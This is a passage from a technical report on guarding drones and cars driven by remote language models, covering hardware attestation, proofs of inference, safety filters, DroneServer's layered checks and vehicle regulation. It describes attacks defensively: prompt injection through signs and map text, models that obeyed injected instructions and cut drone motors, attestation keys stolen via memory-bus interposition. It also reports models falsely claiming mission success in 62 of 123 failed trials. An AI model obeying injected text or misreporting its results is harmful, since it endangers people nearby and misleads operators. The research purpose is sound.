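Tests of general ability won't reveal these changes. In tests by Huang and colleagues, quantization cut Phi-3.5's memory use from 7.12 to 2.11 gigabytes, while its score on a broad knowledge exam fell only from 68.9% to 67.1%. Quantization also slowed four of the five models they compressed on the graphics processor they used. Gemma 2 went from 36.4 to 68.9 milliseconds per token, so a 60-token plan would take 4.1 seconds to write instead of 2.2. Huang and colleagues describe this change as an improvement, although their own measurements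 show a slowdown. A processor designed for 4-bit arithmetic might run the compressed models faster.

### Hardware that vouches for its software

Attestation lets a vehicle's operator check what a remote server is running. It uses a key built into the server's processor by its manufacturer. When the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with that key. The operator compares the fingerprint with the approved one and sends prompts only if they match. The fingerprint must cover the model file as well as the program, or the provider could load a different model into approved software.

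*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel and NVIDIA processors. The hardware encrypts the working memory, so the server's owner cannot read the prompts, and it detects attempts to change them. The graphics processor is used only after it has passed its own check. According to *πCreds* (2026), these protections slow many language-model workloads only slightly, and most of the extra time is spent moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor.

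Song points out that the operator has to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud provider. Researchers have broken the protection on these chips. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues put a device between a server's memory and its socket to record the encrypted data. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same text, and the team used the resulting patterns to extract secret keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device cost less than $1,000 and that the stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's protection. With such a key, an attacker can run a model on an unprotected computer and still present a valid attestation.

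This attack requires physical access to the machine, which is much harder to get in a guarded data centre than in a roadside cabinet. Attestation is therefore weakest on easily reached edge servers, whose owners need it most. A fix seems unlikely soon. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for one, because AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

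Guards and locks don't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors. An operator that relies on attestation should find out which processors its provider uses and reject any whose attestation is known to be broken.

### Proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. It then writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that it has values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations. The proof must pass random checks that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Checking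 a proof is much faster than producing one.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved every step of the computation of a model with 32 billion parameters. For 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds to generate on one graphics processor and another 19 seconds to check. Across the tests, generating a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. No car could wait that long before following a plan. Proving every plan afterwards would also be expensive. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, a car that sent one every two seconds would run up about $115 an hour. The tool list that DroneServer adds to every request is by itself longer than 16,384 tokens, the longest sequence in Solberg's tests.

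The proof also covers a modified model. Ordinary models use approximate arithmetic whose results can vary slightly between machines, so Solberg replaced it with exact whole-number arithmetic. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. An operator would have to run and test the modified version, as with any other compressed model.

FlashProve-Next avoids this by letting the provider run its usual model and checking random samples of the work. It is designed to catch cost-cutting. With its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That might be acceptable to a customer checking whether the advertised model wrote an essay, but changing "north" to "south" in a flight plan could take a single token, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

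Faster methods rely on less certain assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the server takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of its calculation, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. The method assumes that a different model would leave detectably different values in that record. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method added about 1% to the time taken to produce a ten-second answer. Delays like these would be short enough for a mission planner, and even for some robot arms if the model itself were fast enough.

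A proof can also be valid for a worthless model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that some proofs show only that some set of hidden weights produces the given answer. A dishonest provider could choose trivial weights that produce it with hardly any computation. The commitment therefore has to match a model that someone has examined. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can calculate and compare the commitment, but customers of a closed model depend on the provider or an auditor.

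Even a perfect proof that the right model ran does not show that its answer is safe. In the landing tests by Burbano and colleagues, a sign caused GPT-4o to choose the wrong roof. A proof of inference would have confirmed that the genuine model had processed the image correctly, even though its answer was wrong. Such a proof also cannot show whether someone altered the image before it reached the model.

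Proofs may be more useful after an accident, when there is time to produce one for the few plans that matter. If the provider kept the necessary records, investigators could use a proof to establish whether the cloud model had produced a dangerous plan. They could not establish this in the robot design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed.

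## What stops a bad answer from becoming a bad movement?

An operator can treat the remote model's commands as untrusted, because attestation doesn't make a plan safe to follow. The model may output any movement command, but simpler software that runs independently of the model checks every command and can block or change it.

Software that checks commands against fixed rules doesn't need to work out why a command is bad. An order to drive into a wall is equally unacceptable whether the model misread a sign, the model made an ordinary mistake or an intruder rewrote its answer. Defences at the model's input have to recognise an attack, which is harder. Engineers can also test a few fixed rules far more thoroughly than they can test a language model.

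### The nearest safe command

A safety filter is fixed-rule software that enforces physical limits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides such filters into a monitor that checks each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. A car that made an emergency stop at every doubtful command would be a hazard in traffic. Many filters therefore change the command as little as necessary, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes.

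To build one, engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. From all the commands the vehicle can carry out, the filter picks the one closest to the model's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. While h is large, it can fall quickly, so the filter rarely intervenes. As h approaches zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall. If the vehicle starts with h above zero and a suitable command is always available, h never becomes negative. Engineers call an h with this property a control barrier function.

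*From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a safety filter for mobile robots that chooses from a fixed library of simple movements. It discards any that would use up too much of the remaining safety margin, then picks the remaining one nearest to the original command. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier projects that put such filters on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, including one that prevents collisions by correcting the model's movements as the arm works.

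### An obstacle 18 metres ahead

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance that would be left over if the car began an emergency stop now:

h = gap − v²/(2a) − v × t

Here v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and t is the reaction time. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.17 metres before it brakes and 16.08 metres while braking, so it needs about 20.2 metres to stop. If a box falls off a lorry 18 metres ahead, h is −2.2 metres, so the filter blocks the model's command to continue and brakes instead.

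With those settings, the car would still hit the box at about 19 km/h. The filter can't increase the distance available, although braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 16.2 metres. It works better when it detects an obstacle earlier. The table shows the minimum braking it would require at different distances if the car is still travelling at 50 km/h and γ is 1 per second.

| Gap | h | Braking required |
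|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19.8 m | None |
| 30 m | 9.8 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 4.8 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 20.2 m | 0 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 18 m | −2.2 m | As much as possible |

These results depend on the numbers engineers put into the formula. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 28.3 metres, and a filter still set to 6 m/s² would start hard braking too late. Engineers also have to measure the reaction time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision, cut to 290 by changing how the programs on the car's computer exchange data. At 50 km/h, that saves 3.2 metres. Even 290 milliseconds leaves only 10 of the example's 300 for the brakes to respond, so 0.3 seconds is optimistic.

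### Driving safely to the wrong place

A filter based on h will approve an order to drive to the wrong address if the car keeps its distance and obeys every speed limit on the way.

Eslami and Yu describe attacks on cars whose AI agents set goals for a conventional driving system. In one, someone impersonates a trusted source and sends a false traffic warning. The driving agent plans an unnecessary detour, and the fixed safety check approves it because each manoeuvre is safe. In their test with false roadside information, the target speed on a residential road fell from 45 km/h to 9 km/h, which limits on acceleration or distance do not forbid.

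Checks can cover more than physical limits, because an operator usually knows something about what a legitimate mission looks like. A delivery van could carry a list of the day's addresses, and a survey drone could have a boundary it may not cross. Simple software can enforce both without interpreting the model's reasons. These limits reduce the number of wrong places the vehicle can go, but the van could still deliver a parcel to the wrong address on its list.

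The vehicle can also check an unusual order against a second source. A road closure reported by a roadside transmitter should normally appear in the map provider's data. Eslami and Yu recommend comparing information across sensors, maps and time, but they did not test this. They note that these comparisons cause delay, so the vehicle still needs a fixed-rule check for when a comparison takes too long.

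*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated swarm of drones and ground vehicles that responds to an intruder only if radar and a radio-frequency sensor both detect it and a person authorises the mission. In 20 runs where the person refused, the system released no missions. Gathering the evidence took 12.2 seconds on average, with the person's decision time set to zero. Almost all of that was spent waiting for the intruder to come within range of both sensors. That delay may be acceptable before sending a drone to a new destination, but it is too long for a car that needs to brake.

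Human confirmation can also cause what *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls consent fatigue. People who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, so an operator should reserve confirmation for rare and serious actions. The operator should also give the person some information that did not come from the model, because someone who sees only the false road closure that misled the model will probably approve the detour.

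### DroneServer's checks

DroneServer, which lets language models fly drones using MCP and MAVLink, applies several of these ideas. Ramos Silva and Burke designed it assuming that the model might be mistaken or manipulated at any time.

The researchers first made the system unreachable from the public internet. Its computers and drone links are on an encrypted private network, and the only traffic that leaves is the operator's requests to model providers. In September 2026, the researchers scanned all 65,535 TCP ports on each of five machines from outside, and no port responded. They had found earlier that software containers could leave ports open even when a firewall seemed to block them. One of their drone simulators had accepted commands from anyone on the internet.

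DroneServer puts every tool call through a fixed series of checks. It checks who is calling, the drone's state, whether the caller has permission, whether calls are arriving too often, and whether altitude, speed and coordinates are within set limits. If the checking software fails, DroneServer blocks the command. When it refuses a call, it names the broken rule and suggests a remedy so the model can try something else. In ordinary missions on simulated ArduPilot drones, at least one call failed or was refused in 67 trials, and the models went on to succeed in 46 of them.

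The checks are stricter for riskier commands:

| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Getting a mission's status | Allowed even for users who may not command the drone |
| Normal | Taking off, flying to a point | Must pass the ordinary checks |
| Critical | Cutting the motors, clearing a geofence in flight, erasing all logs | Also needs a confirmation token |
| Emergency | Landing or returning to the launch point | Needs no token and has no rate limit |

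A geofence is a boundary on the map that the drone may not cross. An autopilot has its own geofence, but someone can switch it off without triggering an error message. DroneServer therefore keeps a separate geofence and checks whole missions against it before uploading them. If the drone's position data is missing or too old, DroneServer still allows it to land, hold or return, but blocks take-offs and new movements.

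### What happened when models flew

Ramos Silva and Burke ran over 1,000 simulated flights. In the main tests, eleven model configurations attempted eight missions, five times each, on both ArduPilot and PX4. They judged success from flight data, not from the models' reports. On the six legitimate missions, success rates ranged from 75.9% to 100% on ArduPilot and from 60% to 100% on PX4.

The geofence was more reliable than the models. In 110 trials, the models were asked to fly an aircraft 50 kilometres north, outside the permitted zone. The geofence blocked every model that tried to obey, so no aircraft left the zone. This is good evidence that the geofence works against a plain order to leave the zone, but the trials provide little evidence about less obvious violations because they all used the same request.

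The confirmation tokens were less effective. When a model requests a critical action, DroneServer replies with a description of the consequences and a token, which the model must include when it repeats the request. DroneServer rejected every forged token. But some models that had accepted an injected instruction repeated the request with the genuine token and cut the motors. Models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both did this. Only the limits on altitude, speed and location worked in every case. Confirmation would be stronger if it went to a person through a channel the model can't write to. Ramos Silva and Burke propose this but have not built it.

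DroneServer handled all 29 of its designers' test cases, which imitate a hostile or confused commander, as specified. No outside team tried to break it, and its designers acknowledge that they could only test it against attacks they thought of.

The checks themselves take almost no time, and nearly all of the delay comes from the model and from carrying out the command.

| Part of the process | Median time |
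|---|---|
| DroneServer's safety checks | 0.12 ms |
| A complete tool call on ArduPilot | 211 ms |
| A complete tool call on PX4 | 377 ms |
| The model's decision, main tests | 0.65 to 3.05 s, depending on the model |
| The model's decision, through a service that relays requests | 1.4 to 22.2 s |
| The model's decision, on a laptop | 14.5 to 35.3 s |

Models also can't keep time. When the researchers asked them to hover for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 simulated flights were within two seconds of that, and hover times ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. A model has no clock and can let time pass only by making more tool calls, so ordinary software should handle anything with a deadline.

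The researchers used the same server to fly three real quadcopters in netted cages, with a safety pilot who could take over by radio. Twenty-five of the 27 scored flights succeeded. Models from five providers each completed an unfamiliar mission on two of the aircraft, but those ten successes took twenty attempts. In another flight, a model sent an airborne drone a command to fly to a point 30 metres outside the geofence. DroneServer rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. These flights show that the checks work on real aircraft, but flying in a small cage with a pilot nearby is much easier than flying in open country with a poor connection.

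### Who keeps track of a long mission

Long missions went better when DroneServer, rather than the model, kept track of them. The fixed script that ran the 37.8-minute survey disconnected for four minutes, but the drone kept flying and completed all 19 mission items because the autopilot stored the flight plan. DroneServer was also monitoring the battery and had fixed rules to bring the drone home at 25% charge and land it at 10%. In a later test with fuller records, the drone reached four mission items while no program was connected to DroneServer.

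The models failed in six of nine scored trials. The comparison with them is uneven because each model had only one trial and the 37.8-minute flight followed a different route. But the models had the harder task of keeping track of the whole mission and repeatedly checking whether each part was finished.

Across all the tests, the models also reported success to the operator in 62 of 123 failed trials. In 30 of those, the model was repeating a false success message from DroneServer. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the software that keeps the mission's state should also report its progress. That helps only if the software is correct, so an operator still needs independent flight data.

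### The risks that remain in DroneServer

Ramos Silva and Burke say that invented facts and misunderstandings remain a serious risk. DroneServer can block a command that breaks a rule, but it can't determine whether a permitted command is what the operator wanted. For example, it refused hospital coordinates from a map service when they lay outside the geofence, but it would have accepted a false hospital location inside it.

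Text from a map service could contain hidden instructions for the model. An intruder who took over a computer on the private network could bypass its protection against outsiders, and the operator has to trust the company that coordinates that network. DroneServer's log is unsigned, so someone with access could alter it after an accident. The geofence is two-dimensional, so it can't describe a zone whose boundary changes with height. Nobody has established how to certify an aircraft commanded by a model that may respond differently to the same request.

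### Other ways to check commands

*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for small devices that builds similar checks into the format of the commands. Each command has a declared unit, a permitted range and a required permission, which a program called the bridge checks before it sends anything to the device. Declaring units helps prevent a model from sending a Fahrenheit value such as 72 to a heater that expects Celsius.

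Yang gave adversarial prompts to five models, collected the 675 tool calls they made, and ran each call through several checkers. Yang's Device Context Protocol rejected all 138 calls that requested an action without permission, and 78% of the calls produced by prompt injection. Plain MCP schemas, which mainly check that a call has the right format, rejected none of the calls without permission and 1% of those produced by prompt injection. A well-written specification in OpenAPI, an established standard for web services, matched Yang's protocol on both kinds of call. The protocol's main advantage is therefore that it fits on very small devices.

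The 78% figure is also weak evidence about vehicles, because the device was a smart lamp. In 153 of the 160 injection calls, the model had only put the attacker's text in the lamp's label. The other seven would have restarted the lamp, but the permission check blocked them all. After the first run, Yang added limits on the length and content of text, then tested the improved version on the same calls, so new attacks might get past it more often.

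*SINT Protocol* (2026) describes a gateway that combines signed permissions, four levels of approval, and limits on speed, force and location. It also addresses a weakness in DroneServer's log by including in each log entry a fingerprint of the one before, which makes later changes detectable. In a test on a laptop, 99% of checks took 5.1 milliseconds or less, fast enough for a robot that needs a command every 10 milliseconds. But the design has not been tried on a real robot, and frequent approval requests could overload its operators.

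Software can also check the exchange of MAVLink messages against a formal description of the protocol. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) reports a test of this on simulated drones with a 100-waypoint mission. The added delay was small in absolute terms but large relative to the very short delays between programs on a single computer.

Fixed rules work poorly when danger depends on the surroundings, such as when a robot is about to block an emergency exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to take the surroundings into account. This model uses the robot's map to turn the designer's general rules into precise conditions, such as "never go to region 2", and never receives the user's request. Ordinary software then checks the robot's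 plan against those conditions and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

In simulations and on a wheeled Jackal robot, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the conditions, whatever the first model proposes. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the conditions, so a dangerous plan can still pass if the map omits a person or the second model misunderstands a rule.

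RoboGuard did much worse in an independent comparison. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks on a simulated household robot resulted in harm. Harm occurred 47.7% of the time on average without a guard and 23.9% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard intervened in only about 18% of the dangerous trials, too few to explain the whole reduction, so some of it may be chance. The household hazards, such as fire and poisoning, also differed from those in RoboGuard's original tests.

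Giving a guard more information didn't always help. When Wang and colleagues added camera images to the text that a guard called EMBGuard used to screen requests, harm rose from 19.7% to 32.4%. They also found that guards that consult a language model cause the most delay, while purely rule-based ones cause almost none. Guards that check each action just before the robot performs it may intervene after the robot has already carried out part of a dangerous plan. In a demonstration in *RoboSafe* (2025), a real robot arm picked up a knife but stopped before it could swing it about.

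### Where the filter has to run

DroneServer runs on a cloud computer. If its link to the drone fails, it can neither send a dangerous command nor prevent a collision. Anyone who found another way to send MAVLink messages to the drone would bypass DroneServer's checks. The Device Context Protocol has the same weakness in its basic form, since the device treats every message it receives as approved by the bridge.

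The limits that protect people therefore have to run on the vehicle, between the last network connection and the motors. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a robot system that enforces limits close to the motors, so they still apply when other software or the connection fails. The on-board filter is also the natural place to reject expired plans. Permissions, confirmations and mission records can stay on a server, where they are easier to update.

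The model must not be able to change the on-board limits. One model has already trapped its drone by drawing a new geofence, and an attacker could instead tell a model to draw a larger one. Changes to the boundary should therefore require approval from outside the model.

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes putting the guard on a separate layer of silicon attached to the vehicle's AI processor. The guard would monitor the processor and take over if an attack disabled it. Separate hardware would help if an attacker overloaded the processor. But the proposal is untested, and its guard contains several AI agents, which makes it harder to verify than a formula for stopping distance.

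### What the filter must sense for itself

To calculate h, the filter needs its own measurements of speed and distance. If it took the gap from the remote model's description of the scene, anything that made the description wrong could make h wrong too. The filter also needs the age of each measurement. At 50 km/h, a distance reading that is half a second old is 6.9 metres too long. In the example with the box, that would change h from −2.2 to 4.7 metres, wrongly indicating that the car could still stop in time. *Physical AI* recommends monitoring the age and uncertainty of sensor data for this reason, and warns that too much delay can invalidate a filter's guarantee.

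An attacker who falsifies the filter's sensor readings can hide a real obstacle, so that the filter allows a command that leads to a collision, or create a false one, so that the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. If a car has both lidar and radar and the filter always uses the shorter of the two distances, an attacker has to falsify both readings to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake. This is usually safer, but unnecessary braking is dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind. A geofence is easier to defeat. If false satellite signals place a drone 200 metres from its true position, it can cross the boundary while the fence software calculates that it is still inside.

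Sensors can also mislead a filter without an attack. On one of Ramos Silva and Burke's real drones, nearby electronics heated the pressure sensor that measured altitude. At take-off, air from the propellers cooled the sensor, and its altitude reading rose by 0.5 to 0.9 metres for each degree of cooling. The autopilot responded to this false climb by descending, while every display showed a steady height. None of the autopilot, DroneServer or the model could detect the error. The researchers found it by comparing temperature with altitude error, with an AI agent's help, and confirmed it in a test flight with a cooled sensor.

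Simple safety software can have bugs too. The documentation for a library that DroneServer uses gives battery charge as a fraction from 0 to 1, but on ArduPilot the library returned 77 for a battery at 77%. Without a correction, the charge would never have appeared to fall below the 0.25 threshold that sends the drone home. Five times during development, mixed-up definitions of altitude also turned "20 m above home" into an order to fly underground. Engineers can reproduce faults like these and write permanent tests for them, which is much harder with a language model's mistakes.

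Kurshan and colleagues suggest detecting false signals by comparing readings from different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and an accelerometer. When the readings conflict, the filter may be unable to identify the correct one, so it should choose a movement that is safe in either case, which for a car often means slowing down.

If a drone's satellite position becomes unreliable, the drone can't safely use it to fly home, but it may still be able to land. One of Ramos Silva and Burke's quadcopters flew indoors without satellite positioning, using lidar and a sensor that tracks movement across the ground. They did not test it over longer distances, where small errors in position would add up.

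## What do laws and standards require?

Laws and standards determine whether an operator must put a filter on the vehicle, authenticate every command and give every plan an expiry time. These rules cover forged commands fairly well and lost connections unevenly. Usually the only rule that covers a remote model's mistakes is a general duty to operate safely, which lets the manufacturer or operator choose the method.

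### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* explains that it turns a voluntary 2024 standard into a legal minimum for market access. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the vehicle drives itself but a person must take over when prompted, and Level 4, where the vehicle needs no driver within a set area. The standard does not cover automated parking or drones.

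The central requirement of China's mandatory national standard for autonomous driving systems is that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, without creating unreasonable risks for anyone on the road, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The standard also specifies when and how a vehicle must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. One trigger is a Level 3 driver's failure to respond to a request to take over, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026).

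The draft completed on 16 June has the clearest wording on lost connections. 凤凰网科技 reported that it required a vehicle to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own on-board system if communications were unstable or remote assistance failed. Internet Info Agency (2026) described the draft as requiring Level 4 systems to manage risks without remote assistance for the driving itself. In April, Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) noted that an earlier draft had limited the role of remote staff.

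TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance. That text probably keeps the draft's clause on lost communications, because the authorities issued the standard only six weeks after finishing the draft. But neither TechNode nor Global Times's report of the ministry's summary quotes the clause, so this is unconfirmed.

Even if the clause survived, its effect depends heavily on what inspectors accept as "reasonable". By one account, the cars in Wuhan were following a minimal-risk strategy when they stopped on elevated roads. To prevent a repeat, inspectors would have to require a car to leave traffic whenever its brakes, steering and sensors still work.

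It is also unclear how the standard would classify a remote language model. If the model counts as part of the driving system, the manufacturer has to show that the whole system, including the link and the cloud, drives as safely as an attentive person. Code of China's translation of the voluntary standard, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), gives the failure of core computing elements as an example of a serious system failure, and losing a cloud planner would arguably qualify. If the model counts as remote assistance, the draft would require the car to manage without it. Under either reading, a manufacturer would struggle to get approval for a car that can't reach safety without the model.

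Under the June draft, vehicle models that already had approval did not need to comply with the change until 1 August 2028.

Some local rules are more specific. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an overview described in its own text as not authoritative, summarises Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026. When a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised, its operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The operator must also have one remote safety officer for each vehicle, or one for every three if the city agrees. These requirements address the problem of a whole fleet needing help at once, which technical standards for a single car don't cover.

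### Commands, records and liability in China

Since 1 July 2026, vehicles submitted for new type approval have had to meet a separate mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024. It covers external connections, communications, software updates and data. For remote control, the vehicle must verify that a command is genuine and unaltered, refuse unauthorised commands, and keep a command log.

These provisions clearly apply to a phone app that unlocks a car. They apply less clearly to a remote model's plan, because on-board software still has to turn the plan into steering and braking. They also wouldn't stop a harmful order from someone authorized to give it, which is one of the two explanations for the Wuhan stoppage.

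The Chinese standard GB 44497-2024 requires automated vehicles to record driving data. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court told courts they may order manufacturers, operators and others to hand over complete records when the cause of a crash is in doubt. A record made in the car could show which plan the car received, but not whether the remote model wrote it.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published for comment on 28 August, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving is on, unless the company proves that the automated system was not involved. If the legislature passes the draft, a carmaker could not escape a penalty by blaming its cloud provider. Carmakers would therefore have good reason to test remote models thoroughly, though the draft doesn't specify a test for them.

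### Standards for the network

China's industry ministry also approved two standards in 2026 for 5G networks that serve highly automated vehicles. One sets performance requirements and the other covers deployment and testing. According to Gasgoo's *Filling Industry Gap, Two 5G Autonomous Driving Network Standards Take Effect* (2026), they deal with signal coverage, performance indicators, on-site tests and communication security, and took effect on 1 September. Work on them began in March 2023. That August, a Shanghai industry association, 上海市车联网协会, published an earlier version of the performance standard, *支持高级别自动驾驶的 5G 网络性能要求* (2023).

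Before these two standards, network companies and vehicle operators had no common way to measure whether a road's 5G coverage was good enough. A shared test could reveal a dead spot before a fleet starts work there. But industry standards in China are recommendations, and these cover the network rather than the car.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in November the ministry published standards for roadside computing devices, a type of edge server, and for managing the security certificates of vehicles' communication units. These standards are also voluntary and take effect on 1 February 2027.

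### Vehicle cybersecurity under UN rules

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding cybersecurity rule for road vehicles outside China and the United States. In the European Union, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must first show that it has a system for managing cyber risks from a vehicle's development to the end of its life, including risks from suppliers and service providers. The manufacturer must then get approval for each vehicle type.

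An annex to the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer has to consider, including forged and replayed messages, attacks that block communication, and attacks through the servers that support a vehicle. To counter forged messages, the annex calls for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. It also calls for measures to restore an important server if it fails, but the regulation doesn't require a particular manoeuvre in the meantime, such as moving a car clear of a bridge.

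Regulation 155 does not prescribe an engineering method, and many manufacturers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary international standard from 2021. Eslami and Yu argue that the regulation and the standard are both designed for components that behave predictably, and so miss failures in systems that reason, remember and choose tools.

Engineers can use ISO/SAE 21434 to assess the risks of a remote language model even if the model doesn't give the same answer twice. Suppose a printed sign tells the model to drive on when people are crossing. An engineer using the standard starts with the harm, a car hitting a pedestrian, and works out how an attacker could cause it. The engineer rates how severe the harm is and how easy the attack would be, combines the two into a risk level, and decides whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The sign would probably rate as a serious risk, since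 the attacks by Burbano and colleagues needed little more than a printer and a model to practise on.

Eslami and Yu's case is stronger when an engineer has to show that a defence works. A test can show that a car rejects messages with invalid authentication codes. But if a model ignores the sign in 95 out of 100 trials, neither the UN regulation nor the ISO standard specifies whether that failure rate is acceptable. The rate may also change when the provider updates the model. Manufacturers must report changes to a vehicle type that affect its cybersecurity, but updating a model in a remote data centre doesn't change any part of the vehicle.

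Cybersecurity rules also don't cover a model that misreads a scene when no attacker is involved. Two voluntary standards are more relevant. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. On 10 November 2026, China published six draft guidance documents on vehicle AI, with subjects including information security, risk assessment and the testing of end-to-end driving systems. Comments close on 10 December, and the final documents won't be binding.

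### UN and European rules on automated driving

Governments approved a UN global technical regulation on automated driving, now number 26, in June 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京青年报. It isn't binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law. UN Regulation 185 is its companion for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Both rely heavily on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough. China's ministry says its own standard includes all the core technical requirements of the global regulation.

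A safety case could cover a remote model, but someone would have to decide how old the model's plans may be. The rules describe driving as a task performed in "real time". According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, non-binding draft guidance from November 2026 interprets this as allowing a vehicle to combine sensor readings with other information, such as maps. A map of a junction can stay correct for months, so the guidance is weak support for steering by a plan more than a second old.

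Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States asked in November for authority to amend both texts. They plan to have the first set of draft amendments by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, so a specific rule on remote models is probably years away.

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March. The 2022 regulation allowed a remote operator to assist a vehicle but not to drive it, so the automated system had to keep driving. A remote model that chose each manoeuvre would fit poorly with that rule.

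### California

California regulates driverless cars through permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles. Under rules the department adopted in 2018, a company needs a communication link between the car and a remote operator before it can test without a driver. It must also certify that its cars can detect and respond to cyber-attacks and false control commands. In April 2025, the department proposed a broad revision of the rules, with separate requirements for people who drive remotely and people who only advise.

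From July 2026, a state law requires companies to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes when emergency officials declare it off limits. This is sensible during a fire, but it means companies must maintain a way to command many cars at once, which an intruder could misuse.

### Drones beyond the operator's sight

In the United States, most small commercial drones fly under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules. The pilot must keep the aircraft in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. The pilot must also check before take-off that the control link works, and ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". That wording covers jamming, a cloud outage and a model that stops responding, but it doesn't specify whether the drone should hover, land or fly home.

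In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed new rules, Part 108, to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Staff would supervise largely automated aircraft instead of flying each one by hand, and operators would need policies to protect their networks from intruders. A remote model could do more of the work under these rules than under Part 107, which makes a human pilot responsible for the flight even if a model chose the route. Holding the pilot responsible makes it clear whom to blame but doesn't make the route safer.

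### Official advice on language models

The most direct official statement on language models is in non-binding guidance. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from other allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also recommend human oversight and a way for equipment to keep working safely when the AI fails.

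The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, but its reasoning also applies to drones and cars. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety decision. Braking for a pedestrian obviously counts, while choosing a landing site looks like a navigation decision but is also a safety decision if people are standing there. DroneServer's fixed limits follow much of the advice, but the model still chooses where the drone goes within those limits.

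### Remote staff in other countries

The best-known political dispute over remote dependence concerns remote human assistants rather than language models. Senator Edward Markey called Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines "unacceptable" and a potential safety and security risk, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Waymo replied that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, roughly half in the Philippines, and that it trains its overseas staff in US road law. Representative Earl Carter has asked the transport secretary to investigate.

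Tesla, a Waymo competitor, told California regulators that all its remote operators are in the United States. It claimed that domestic staff know local road rules better, have better network connections and are less exposed to cyber-attacks. Thubron reports no measurements to support these claims. Tesla's service also had human drivers in its cars at the time, so it needed less remote help.
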